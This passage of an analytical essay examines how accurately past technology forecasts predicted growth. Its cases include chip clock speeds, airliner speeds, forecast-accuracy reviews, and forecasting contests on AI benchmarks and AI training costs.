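where N is the number of transistors, a is the share of them that switch in each cycle, C is the electrical capacitance of each one, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and reduce the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls by k, V² falls by k², and the clock can run k times faster, so each transistor uses k² times less power. Since k² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, the power per square centimetre doesn't change. For three decades chip makers could increase speed in this way without a matching increase in heat per unit of area.

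But transistors leak current when the voltage gets too low, and by the early 2000s the leakage was too large to ignore. If the voltage stays fixed, each smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as before, and power per square centimetre rises by a factor of k². With the usual k of 1.4, this density doubles with each generation of chips. Intel's desktop processors had already risen from about 15 watts in 1993 to 115 watts in 2004.

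Engineers had foreseen the problem. In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, told a conference that chips would have the power density of a nuclear reactor by 2005 if existing trends continued. The roadmap also allowed for some slowdown. Its forecast of a rise from about 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 11.5 GHz in 2010 meant that clock speeds would double every 3.3 years instead of every two.

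The number of transistors on a chip, the subject of Moore's law, kept growing after clock speeds stalled. Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. A forecaster in 2001 had decades of steady data on both quantities from the same companies. Little in the data showed which trend would end first, but the forecaster could have found signs of it in the physics of heat.

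### Aircraft speed and the causes of a slowdown

Airliners also got steadily faster for decades and then stopped. They cruised at about 160 km/h in the 1920s and over 900 km/h by 1960, roughly their speed today. In the 1960s, American officials expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Congress ended funding for the American design in 1971, and airlines outside the Soviet Union flew only 14 supersonic airliners, all Concordes. Faster flight was physically possible, and Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound until 2003. But it used a great deal of fuel per passenger, and governments restricted supersonic flights over land because of the noise.

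Some of these causes were easier to foresee than others. Coffman and Odlyzko showed that an outsider could check the figures on internet traffic within months. Engineers could calculate the heat limit several years ahead, though many expected to get round it as they had earlier obstacles. The cost of nuclear plants was already rising while utilities were still placing orders. Solar modules got cheaper as the industry grew, so a forecaster could have told the two technologies apart by comparing the trends in cost and capacity. Political resistance is the hardest to foresee. The Austrian referendum was very close, and nobody could have predicted the result from a capacity curve.

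The amount of warning also affects how a forecaster should allow for a slowdown. The damped trends described earlier reduce growth a little at each step, which suits technologies whose costs rise gradually or whose market slowly fills, but not those whose growth stops suddenly. The nuclear agency's forecast and the chip roadmap both assumed slower growth than in the recent past, and they were still 13 and three times too high, respectively. A forecaster who suspects a sudden stop does better to give a separate probability that growth ends altogether.

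### Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*

We can't tell how often forecasters expect too much by picking well-known failures, as above. For that we need lists of forecasts written before anyone knew the outcomes. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each of the 100 forecasts. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the scale, which ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the experts wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included direct satellite television broadcasts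 to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. He suggested that in 1967 people could already see "sustained trends of increasing capabilities and declining costs" in computing. This supports trend-followers because it suggests that forecasters could have identified the more predictable fields in advance. But Albright proposed the explanation after seeing the scores and did not test it on another list.

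Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of between one in six and five in six. The items on the main list must therefore have seemed more than 83% likely. If they had entered 90% for each one, their Brier score would have been

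0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

while entering 50% every time would have earned 0.25. A more cautious forecaster with no knowledge of technology would have beaten them comfortably.

### Hit rates in larger collections

Several reviews have scored hundreds of forecasts from many sources. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examined nine features of each forecast, such as its method, the type of technology and where it was published. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than the rest, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones.

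A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this measure, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. The forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late.

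New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes an extension of this project for the US Defense Department. The extension increased the number of forecasts checked against later events from 310 to 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion.

Forecasts of military technology did much better in one study. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts for 2020 published in the 1990s, including some from a novel about a future war. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each had come true, and the average was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as weapons, armour and vehicles,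 averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar difference between fields.

The gap between 76% and 14% comes mostly from a difference in scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as fully achieved if by 2020 anyone in the world had sold it, used it experimentally, or demonstrated a finished prototype in tests. A technology that arrived 15 years early therefore counted as a success, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. Wide use was not required, so by the same standard a 1960s forecast of supersonic airliners by 1990 would have been correct, even though the fleet never reached 500 aircraft. Kott and Perconti defend their rule by arguing that a technology's spread depends on markets and politics as well as on the technology itself.

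They also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made". Both worked for the Army's research laboratory, whose long-term planning depends on forecasts like these. They were also using these forecasts to argue that such forecasting is valuable.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of long-range forecasts on many subjects, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which took predictions from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000*. Mullins, who had also worked on the 2013 paper, used the same 30% rule. Researchers could check 435 forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

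| Method | Successful forecasts | Success rate | Events that happened at all | Average timing of those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 52 | 0.6 years later than forecast |
| Trends described in words | 15 of 37 | 41% | 25 | 0.4 years earlier |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 63 | 1.4 years earlier |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 64 | 0.8 years earlier |
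| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 19 | 6.3 years earlier |

The success rate here was similar at all horizons, at 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11- to 20-year forecasts and 36% for longer ones. Twelve of the 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* succeeded. That is a lower share than on Albright's list, but Mullins checked forecasts on many subjects and applied a stricter rule on timing.

The ranking by method is uncertain because it rests on few sources. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one study, published by Gordon and Helmer at the RAND Corporation in 1964. The numerical trends came from three documents with very different results. NASA's space forecasts succeeded 19 times out of 28, the United Nations' city population forecasts 17 times out of 40, and the Food and Agriculture Organization's forecasts twice out of ten. The method may matter less than the subject and the care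 that each group took. Half of the numerical forecasts were about populations, which grow slowly, so they are weak evidence about technologies that double every few years.

Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. Her test could not establish this, because it could only detect methods that did significantly worse than the guess. Expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time, which was not significantly worse, but that is no evidence that it was better. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, is also unconvinced by its model of a random guess.

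### Too early or too late?

Mullins also reports that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late. If so, they had no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate growth. But she could measure timing only for forecasts of events that happened, which made up 236 of the 423 forecasts left after she excluded 12 that missed by more than 23 years.

The other 187 had not come true when she checked. Some may have been wrong in ways unrelated to speed, such as predicting that a country's share of something would stay the same. But many must have been about things that forecasters expected but that never arrived. If those were counted as predictions that came too early, overshooting would clearly be more common than undershooting.

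The expert forecasts are the clearest example. About two thirds of the events the experts predicted had not happened, so they overestimated how many technologies would succeed. They also underestimated the technologies that did succeed. The 19 events that happened came on average 6.3 years before the date the experts had given, a gap too large to be explained by chance alone.

This result also weakens an earlier finding by Fye and colleagues that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In the later study, only about a third of the events that experts predicted happened, compared with about two thirds of those predicted from numerical trends. Neither finding is secure, because almost all the expert forecasts came from one document.

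### Which trends people remember

Muehlhauser complains that believers in long-range forecasting list predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list famous failures. Both sides of the dispute about growth also choose their examples by outcome. Critics of cautious forecasters point to solar power, which they remember because it kept growing. Defenders of caution point to nuclear power, supersonic airliners, and early promises about self-driving cars, which they remember because growth stopped or never arrived.

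The reviews reduce this problem, but they have their own bias. They check whether published predictions that something will happen came true, so a forecaster who never mentioned a technology that later spread everywhere is not penalized. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, because failing to foresee a weapon can be as serious as expecting one that never comes. Such reviews therefore reveal overestimates much more easily than underestimates, whereas the critics of the solar projections were looking for underestimates.

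Neither approach provides the number that a forecaster needs. Suppose that a share s of steep, steady trends continue at their old rate until the forecast date, and the rest stop at once. Let G be the growth expected from the full trend, on a logarithmic scale, and let w be the fraction of it that the forecaster includes. Her average squared error is

s(1 − w)²G² + (1 − s)w²G²

which is smallest when w = s. The right weight on the trend is therefore simply the share of such trends that continue.

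The quantity stands at 10 and would reach 160 after four more doublings. A forecaster who remembers mostly successes and puts s at 90% should forecast 121, while one who remembers mostly failures and puts s at 20% should forecast 17. Both follow a base rate and do the arithmetic correctly.

Estimating s properly would mean choosing a past date, listing every quantity that had grown steadily for, say, ten years by then, and counting how many kept growing for another ten. A list for 1970 would have included nuclear capacity and the number of transistors on a chip. None of these reviews did this. They scored separate events instead of growth rates, and most of their forecasts were not based on trends. The cost data that economists used to test Wright's law come closer, but researchers compiled them after the fact, and costs can keep falling after sales have stalled.

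Computing and information technology scored higher than other fields in both Albright's list and the military forecasts, which suggests that s differs between fields. That difference would be useful for forecasting AI, but a field's record can mislead. Clock speeds were also part of computing, and anyone who relied on the field's good record to forecast them in 2001 would have been about three times too high by 2010.

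## The MATH and MMLU forecasting contests, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. The chip makers who overestimated clock speeds had decades of data, but these forecasters had much less, and one of the benchmarks was only five months old. Forecasts for two of them, MATH and MMLU, were so low that people who think forecasters underestimate AI have cited them ever since.

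### The two benchmarks

Researchers at Berkeley built MATH from 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A system has to work out each answer rather than choose from a list. The best AI model scored 6.9%, while the computer science undergraduates they tested scored between 40% and 90%. Scores rose very slowly with model size, so the researchers concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models if this trend continued.

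In issue 240 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2021) called MATH "unbeatable". In the same item he listed four earlier language benchmarks that new models had beaten, but presented MATH as an area where making models larger did not help. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do.

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Random guessing scores about 25%. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that most models did little better than that when the test came out in 2020. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored 44%, compared with an expert level of 89.8%.

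Both tests later became too easy to show differences between the leading systems. A forecasting question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. By then, the best models also matched experts on MMLU.

### The first forecasts

Steinhardt's group commissioned six questions on Hypermind, an online forecasting platform. According to his *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), two were about the geopolitics of AI and four about AI capabilities. For each benchmark, contestants entered a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The prize fund was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 participants. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, but Steinhardt found them through Hypermind, and they may not have had the tournament record that term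 usually implies.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH. However, progress on the altered images was slower than they expected.

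Google published the MATH score, achieved by its Minerva system, on the day of the deadline. Steinhardt puts the previous best at about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Instead, forecasters would have underestimated the following year's score, for which the median forecast was 21%.

### What went wrong on MATH

In August 2021 Steinhardt was surprised by how much progress the contestants expected on MATH. Their median forecasts were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Going from 6.9% to 52% in under four years means doubling about every 16 months. Someone who anchored on the status quo would have stayed near 7%. Google still reached the contestants' 2025 forecast three years early.

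The contestants also had no well-established trend to follow. MATH was too new to have a record of past scores, and the one trend its makers had measured was that accuracy rose only slightly with model size. Anyone who extended that trend would probably have forecast even lower scores than the contestants did.

*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) lists several improvements that Google combined in Minerva. The model had extra training on mathematical and technical text, and it wrote out its reasoning step by step. It also answered each problem many times and gave the most common answer, which added almost 17 points, while making the model nearly nine times larger added about seven. The makers of MATH were therefore largely right about model size, but the forecasters underestimated how quickly researchers would find and combine other improvements.

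Steinhardt also bought a forecast for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Small prizes might have made the Hypermind contestants careless, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter. Samotsvety's members were better paid and could enter any distribution they liked. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would exceed 50.3%, while the Hypermind contestants had put the median for 2025 at 52%.

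Eli Lifland, a Samotsvety member who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, also entered the Hypermind contest and has estimated how much the interface affected his forecasts. On MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that his range would have included the result if the interface had allowed a wider one. In his notes from the time, he asked, "Why is the max SD so low???", referring to the largest standard deviation allowed. On MATH, he had not used the widest range available. He would have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several distributions, but he was 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

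Lifland reports in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he ranked first on the overall leaderboard of INFER, another forecasting platform, but 70th of 146 in Hypermind's 2022 round. This is one person's record, but we would expect it if skill in one tournament carries over poorly to questions about AI.

Knowing more about machine learning might not have helped. Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the contestants did, and he was not sure that even the top of his range would have included 50%. He suspected that most of his colleagues would have been further off, but they had not registered forecasts to check. A mid-2022 survey of AI researchers, described in Planned Obsolescence, provides better evidence. The researchers expected AI to need years to reach milestones such as writing an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them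 within months. If experts were as surprised as forecasters, the habits of tournament forecasters cannot fully explain the underestimates.

Two bad misses are a small sample. When a reader suggested that such errors should make everyone expect faster progress, Lifland warned against revising expectations too much. He cited an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that its users had expected more progress than occurred.

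### The forecasts for June 2023

Steinhardt responded to the surprise by publishing his own forecasts in July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group. This table compares his medians with those on the two platforms from around the same time. The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's comment on his post.

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
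| Metaculus | 74% | 83% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind did best on MATH, because its range was narrower and still included the result, but worst overall, because the MMLU result was far outside its range.

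Hypermind's success on MATH depended on a rule about training data. The 69.6% came from an OpenAI paper that also described a version of the model scoring about ten points higher, but that version did not count because OpenAI had trained it on excluded data. If it had counted, Hypermind's median would have been about 15 points too low. Steinhardt, who had the final say on ambiguous results, admitted that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to both make forecasts and resolve them.

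Hypermind's second MMLU forecast looks much more like status-quo anchoring than anything in the first round. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. Steinhardt calculated that a system combining their strengths would score 74.2%. The median Hypermind forecast for a year later was 72.5%, less than researchers could apparently reach by combining existing methods. In 2021 the contestants had expected a rise of 13 points in under a year. After the score rose by more than 23, they expected only another five. One participant thought that Hypermind's display of the current record might have lowered the forecasts of less-informed contestants.

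Steinhardt also compared these groups with the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament that included the Olympiad question. Those forecasters had predicted scores for 2024 instead of 2023, so he used the August 2023 Metaculus forecast for 2024 in place of the actual results. That forecast put the chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile at 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU, compared with the 5% expected from well-calibrated ranges. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%, respectively.

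Steinhardt therefore ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The middle of the ranking is provisional, because he was checking forecasts against another forecast. The experts may also have done better partly because they heard about Minerva in time. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was only 55%, which he attributes to their not having foreseen Minerva.

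### How quickly scores rise on a new benchmark

Lifland thought he had neglected a useful base rate, the speed of progress on newly published language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, AI systems passed the human score in about a year and a half. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave the example of LAMBADA, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. The best score on MATH rose almost exactly as fast. Evans thought even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged he was judging with hindsight.

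Suppose a forecaster in August 2021 had expected one new benchmark in four to follow LAMBADA's path and the other three to improve as slowly as the Hypermind contestants expected for MATH. Her median for June 2022 would still have been below 20%, but she would have given about a 25% chance to a score near 50%, which the contestants had all but ruled out. The better reference class would mostly have corrected the range of her forecast and left its median too low.

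Looking at past benchmarks also helped in the second round, when it gave Steinhardt a reason to expect slower progress. He noticed that scores often jumped soon after a benchmark's publication and then rose more slowly. He estimated that the MATH score had risen 2.9 points a month since March 2021, a pace that would have taken it to 85.1% by June 2023. He assumed that progress would slow to 60% of that pace, which gave a forecast of 71%. The actual gain was 55% of what the earlier pace implied.

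He thought MMLU had already passed its early jump, so he assumed scores would rise at 75% of their past pace of 1.2 points a month. Starting from 74.2%, the score a combined system could reach, this gave 85%, close to GPT-4's 86.4%. Starting from the published record of 67.5%, it would have given 78%, and even the full past pace would have given only 82%, so the starting point mattered more than the assumed slowdown.

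For MATH he also estimated how much each known improvement might add, and allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. Together with the rates, these gave a median of 71%. He raised it to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%, and this moved his forecast slightly further from the actual result.

SuperGLUE and LAMBADA are a biased sample, like the famous trends that each side of the dispute cites, because people remember them for how quickly systems improved. Scores on the altered images rose much more gradually. As of 2022, Lifland had not seen a thorough analysis of how fast scores usually rise on new benchmarks.

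## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 to 2025

The Hypermind contestants may not have been superforecasters, and Steinhardt had to compare the groups before the 2024 scores existed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest that included the Olympiad question, allows a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters and specialists the same questions, and in 2025 it scored both groups on the questions whose answers were known by then. The tournament also covered technologies other than AI, so we can see how the same people did on those.

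### Who took part and how it worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, presumably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The tournament's own report lists the 80 experts by field: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the AI forecasts with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but seems to have swapped the two numbers.

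*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group to debate again and submit new forecasts. For questions about amounts, participants entered five points of a probability distribution, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

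The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to shared estimates. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, reports that the two groups did not reach them.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. It suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when any embarrassment over a wrong forecast is far off. Questions about 2024 leave less room for this because their answers come sooner.

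### Four surprises in AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. For four AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group had given to what happened. Three of these were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long passages.

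| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark percentages appear to be the chances forecasters gave of a score at least as high as the one achieved. If so, sound forecasts would average about 50% over many such questions. The superforecasters averaged 12% on the three benchmarks and the experts 30%, so both groups underestimated the scores, the superforecasters by more.

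On this reading, the superforecasters did better than the Hypermind contestants, whose 90% ranges missed the 2022 results on MATH and MMLU. A 90% range leaves 5% of the probability above it, so a figure of 7.2% or 9.3% puts the result just inside the superforecasters' range.

Four questions are a small sample. If they were independent, people with sound forecasts would do as badly as the superforecasters less than 1% of the time and as badly as the experts about 13% of the time, according to Fisher's method, which combines the four probabilities into one. But the same few companies were training larger language models, which helped to raise all four results. If the results had been perfectly correlated, they would amount to one event, to which the superforecasters gave about one chance in ten and the experts one in four. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between these extremes. The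 resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress, but the institute's summary doesn't give such probabilities for them.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The institute had asked them about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and about direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air.

| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
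|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 1.7 times what the superforecasters expected and 2.1 times what the experts expected. For direct air capture, the superforecasters' forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. According to the International Energy Agency, plants were already capturing almost 10,000 tonnes a year in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly right.

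The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. A group that consistently forecasts less growth than another will do better on technologies that stall and worse on those that keep growing, so its overall score will depend on how many of each the tournament includes.

But the superforecasters sometimes predicted rapid growth. Their median forecast for direct air capture was a 32-fold rise, or five doublings, in little more than two years. Direct air capture had no long record of growth like solar power's. The forecasts probably relied on announced plants and on the generous subsidies the United States introduced in August 2022, halfway through the tournament. A forecaster who trusted measured growth more than announcements would have been cautious about direct air capture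 but not about AI benchmarks.

### Superforecasters, experts and the two simple rules

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between a median participant and one at the 57th percentile. This gap could have been due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at the 3rd percentile of participants.

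However, individual participants did not beat either the no-change rule or trend extrapolation. Both rules in effect predict that nothing unprecedented will happen by a deadline, so they differ mostly on questions about measured quantities. Neither rule comes with a range of uncertainty, so their scores also depend on the spread researchers attach to them.

The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about slow-moving quantities whose trends persisted. The Good Judgment Project's questions had a similar mix of outcomes, but its organisers tried to leave out questions with obvious answers. That is hard to do in a tournament about catastrophes, because most are very unlikely to happen within two years.

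The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The summary does not report the rules' scores by field, so these comparisons apply only to the whole set of questions. They support using trends as a starting point, but are little evidence about quantities that double every few months.

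The comparison with the rules also doesn't show which rule a forecaster should have used on AI. A no-change forecast would have been excellent for direct air capture but poor for MATH. Extending a trend would have been sensible for solar power but difficult for an AI benchmark with only one or two earlier scores.

### The cost of the largest AI training run

Question 46 asked how much the most expensive AI experiment would spend on computing by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. This is a nearly ideal test of the claim about growth, because spending is not capped at 100% and forecasters had several years of figures. The organisers also published the teams' written reasons.

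*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, where XPT stands for the tournament's name, compares the answers with figures that Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, used in a model of its own. For the end of 2024, the median superforecaster expected $35 million and the median expert $60 million. Epoch put spending at $60 million already. The forecasts also implied very different rates of growth:

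| Source | Yearly growth in spending | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 7 to 11 years |
| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 4 to 13 years |
| Epoch | 34% to 91.4% | 1 to 2.4 years |

Here the experts' range overlaps with that of the superforecasters and falls well short of Epoch's.

Many of the low forecasts assumed that growth had already stopped. One team quoted by Hadshar wrote that costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another calculated that, on an older trend, the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had cost only $4.6 million. The older trend was at least 40 times too high, so forecasters had good reason to distrust it.

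They also argued that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms might offset the cost of larger models. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla had suggested that developers would run short of text to train on. One team therefore predicted that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". Those who forecast higher spending pointed to competition between rich companies and to the money that AI products might soon earn.

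One team explained that its lower forecasts came from applying "a modest multiplier" to present costs, while its higher ones followed Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months. She expected the cost to reach about $80 million by the end of 2021, eight times what one team thought the largest runs still cost in 2022. She later became somewhat less confident that the cost would reach $1 billion by 2025.

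On this question, the experts, who were better informed, began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters. Discussion led the experts to lower their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. Both groups' final forecasts were less accurate than the experts' first ones.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, but did not announce it until March 2023. Epoch's early estimate of its training cost was $50 million, already above the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, so *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* called that forecast "already inaccurate". Epoch later estimated that, at hardware rental prices, GPT-4 cost about $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, about $191 million. Spreading the purchase price of the chips over their working life gives lower figures,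 including about $40 million for GPT-4, only slightly more than the superforecasters expected for 2024.

Part of the error came from the starting figure. A forecaster who believed in mid-2022 that the largest run cost $10 million would have had to expect growth of about 65% a year to reach $35 million by the end of 2024, which is well within Epoch's range. Even at the top of that range, 91.4% a year, she would have reached only $51 million. So for 2024, a superforecaster who started from $10 million was applying fast growth to a figure that was several times too low, partly because the most expensive run was still secret. The implied growth of 6% to 11% a year is harder to excuse, because a secret model does not explain why spending should take seven years or more to double.

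Some of the information was public. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, reportedly about half of it as computing. That half was more than 14 times the superforecasters' median forecast of spending on the largest single run in 2024. But they made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out and before Microsoft's much larger investment in early 2023. A company also does not spend its whole computing budget on one run.

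### Stale data and a trend nobody could judge

Out-of-date figures also distorted forecasts on question 47, about the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing power. According to one team's summary, five of its eight forecasters used faulty data. Another commentator explained that many had relied on an old Wikipedia table linked in the question. As a result, some forecasts for 2024 were worse than what chips had already achieved. The commentator thought the difference in data "fully explains" the spread of forecasts for that year. By 2023, Epoch's estimate of current prices was already outside the tournament's 90% range.

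Relying on an old figure matters more when forecasting growing quantities than when forecasting elections. An old figure may be too high or too low if the quantity goes up and down, but it always understates progress if the quantity keeps improving, so carelessness alone produces forecasts that are too cautious.

Question 48 had better data. OpenAI researchers had found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. One team extended this rate and got a 382-fold improvement by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. Others doubted that the pace could last. One wrote that a rate like this "is often very hard to sustain" and usually falls back towards the average. Another noted that nobody seemed to have submitted results to OpenAI's public leaderboard.

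A third team could not choose between stagnation and growth. "Base rate thinking does not help much with this question," it wrote, and stagnation might be "just as plausible as further exponential growth". Under the rule derived earlier for weighing trends, if the chances are equal, the forecast that minimises the squared error includes half the growth on a logarithmic scale, which is about 130-fold by 2024 and 650-fold by 2030. That is far below the full trend but far above the current 44-fold. The team's uncertainty justified a middling forecast with a very wide range, not a forecast of no change.

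Such differences add up in a long-range model. Cotra's model estimated when companies could afford enough computing to build AI that would transform the economy. With her own inputs from 2020, it gave about a 46% chance by 2050. Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for chip prices, spending and efficiency into the same model, and it gave 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The superforecasters did not have to accept Cotra's model, and their own stated views were more sceptical still. But much of the difference between the model's two results came from their forecasts of how fast spending and chip prices would change.

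### Groupthink, effort and expertise

One reader of the training-cost forecasts saw them as a sign of groupthink. In this view, people who do well in tournaments learn to defer to one another because the others are usually right, and they keep doing so on subjects where nobody has a good record.

The sequence of forecasts doesn't fit deference well. The superforecasters' forecasts were already far below the experts' before the two groups met, and then rose slightly. The experts moved towards the superforecasters, which could be deference but could also be a response to plausible arguments about the failed trend. Karger and colleagues found that neither group materially changed the other's views, which also counts against general deference. People who had read the same old table or relied on the same published costs would have made similar forecasts without deferring to anyone.

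Taking the median helps only to the extent that people make different errors, so a large gain from it means that participants did not all make the same errors on the 38 questions as a whole. The gain does not show that this was true of the AI questions. Almost everyone's forecasts on those were too low, and a median cannot remove an error that most of the group shares.

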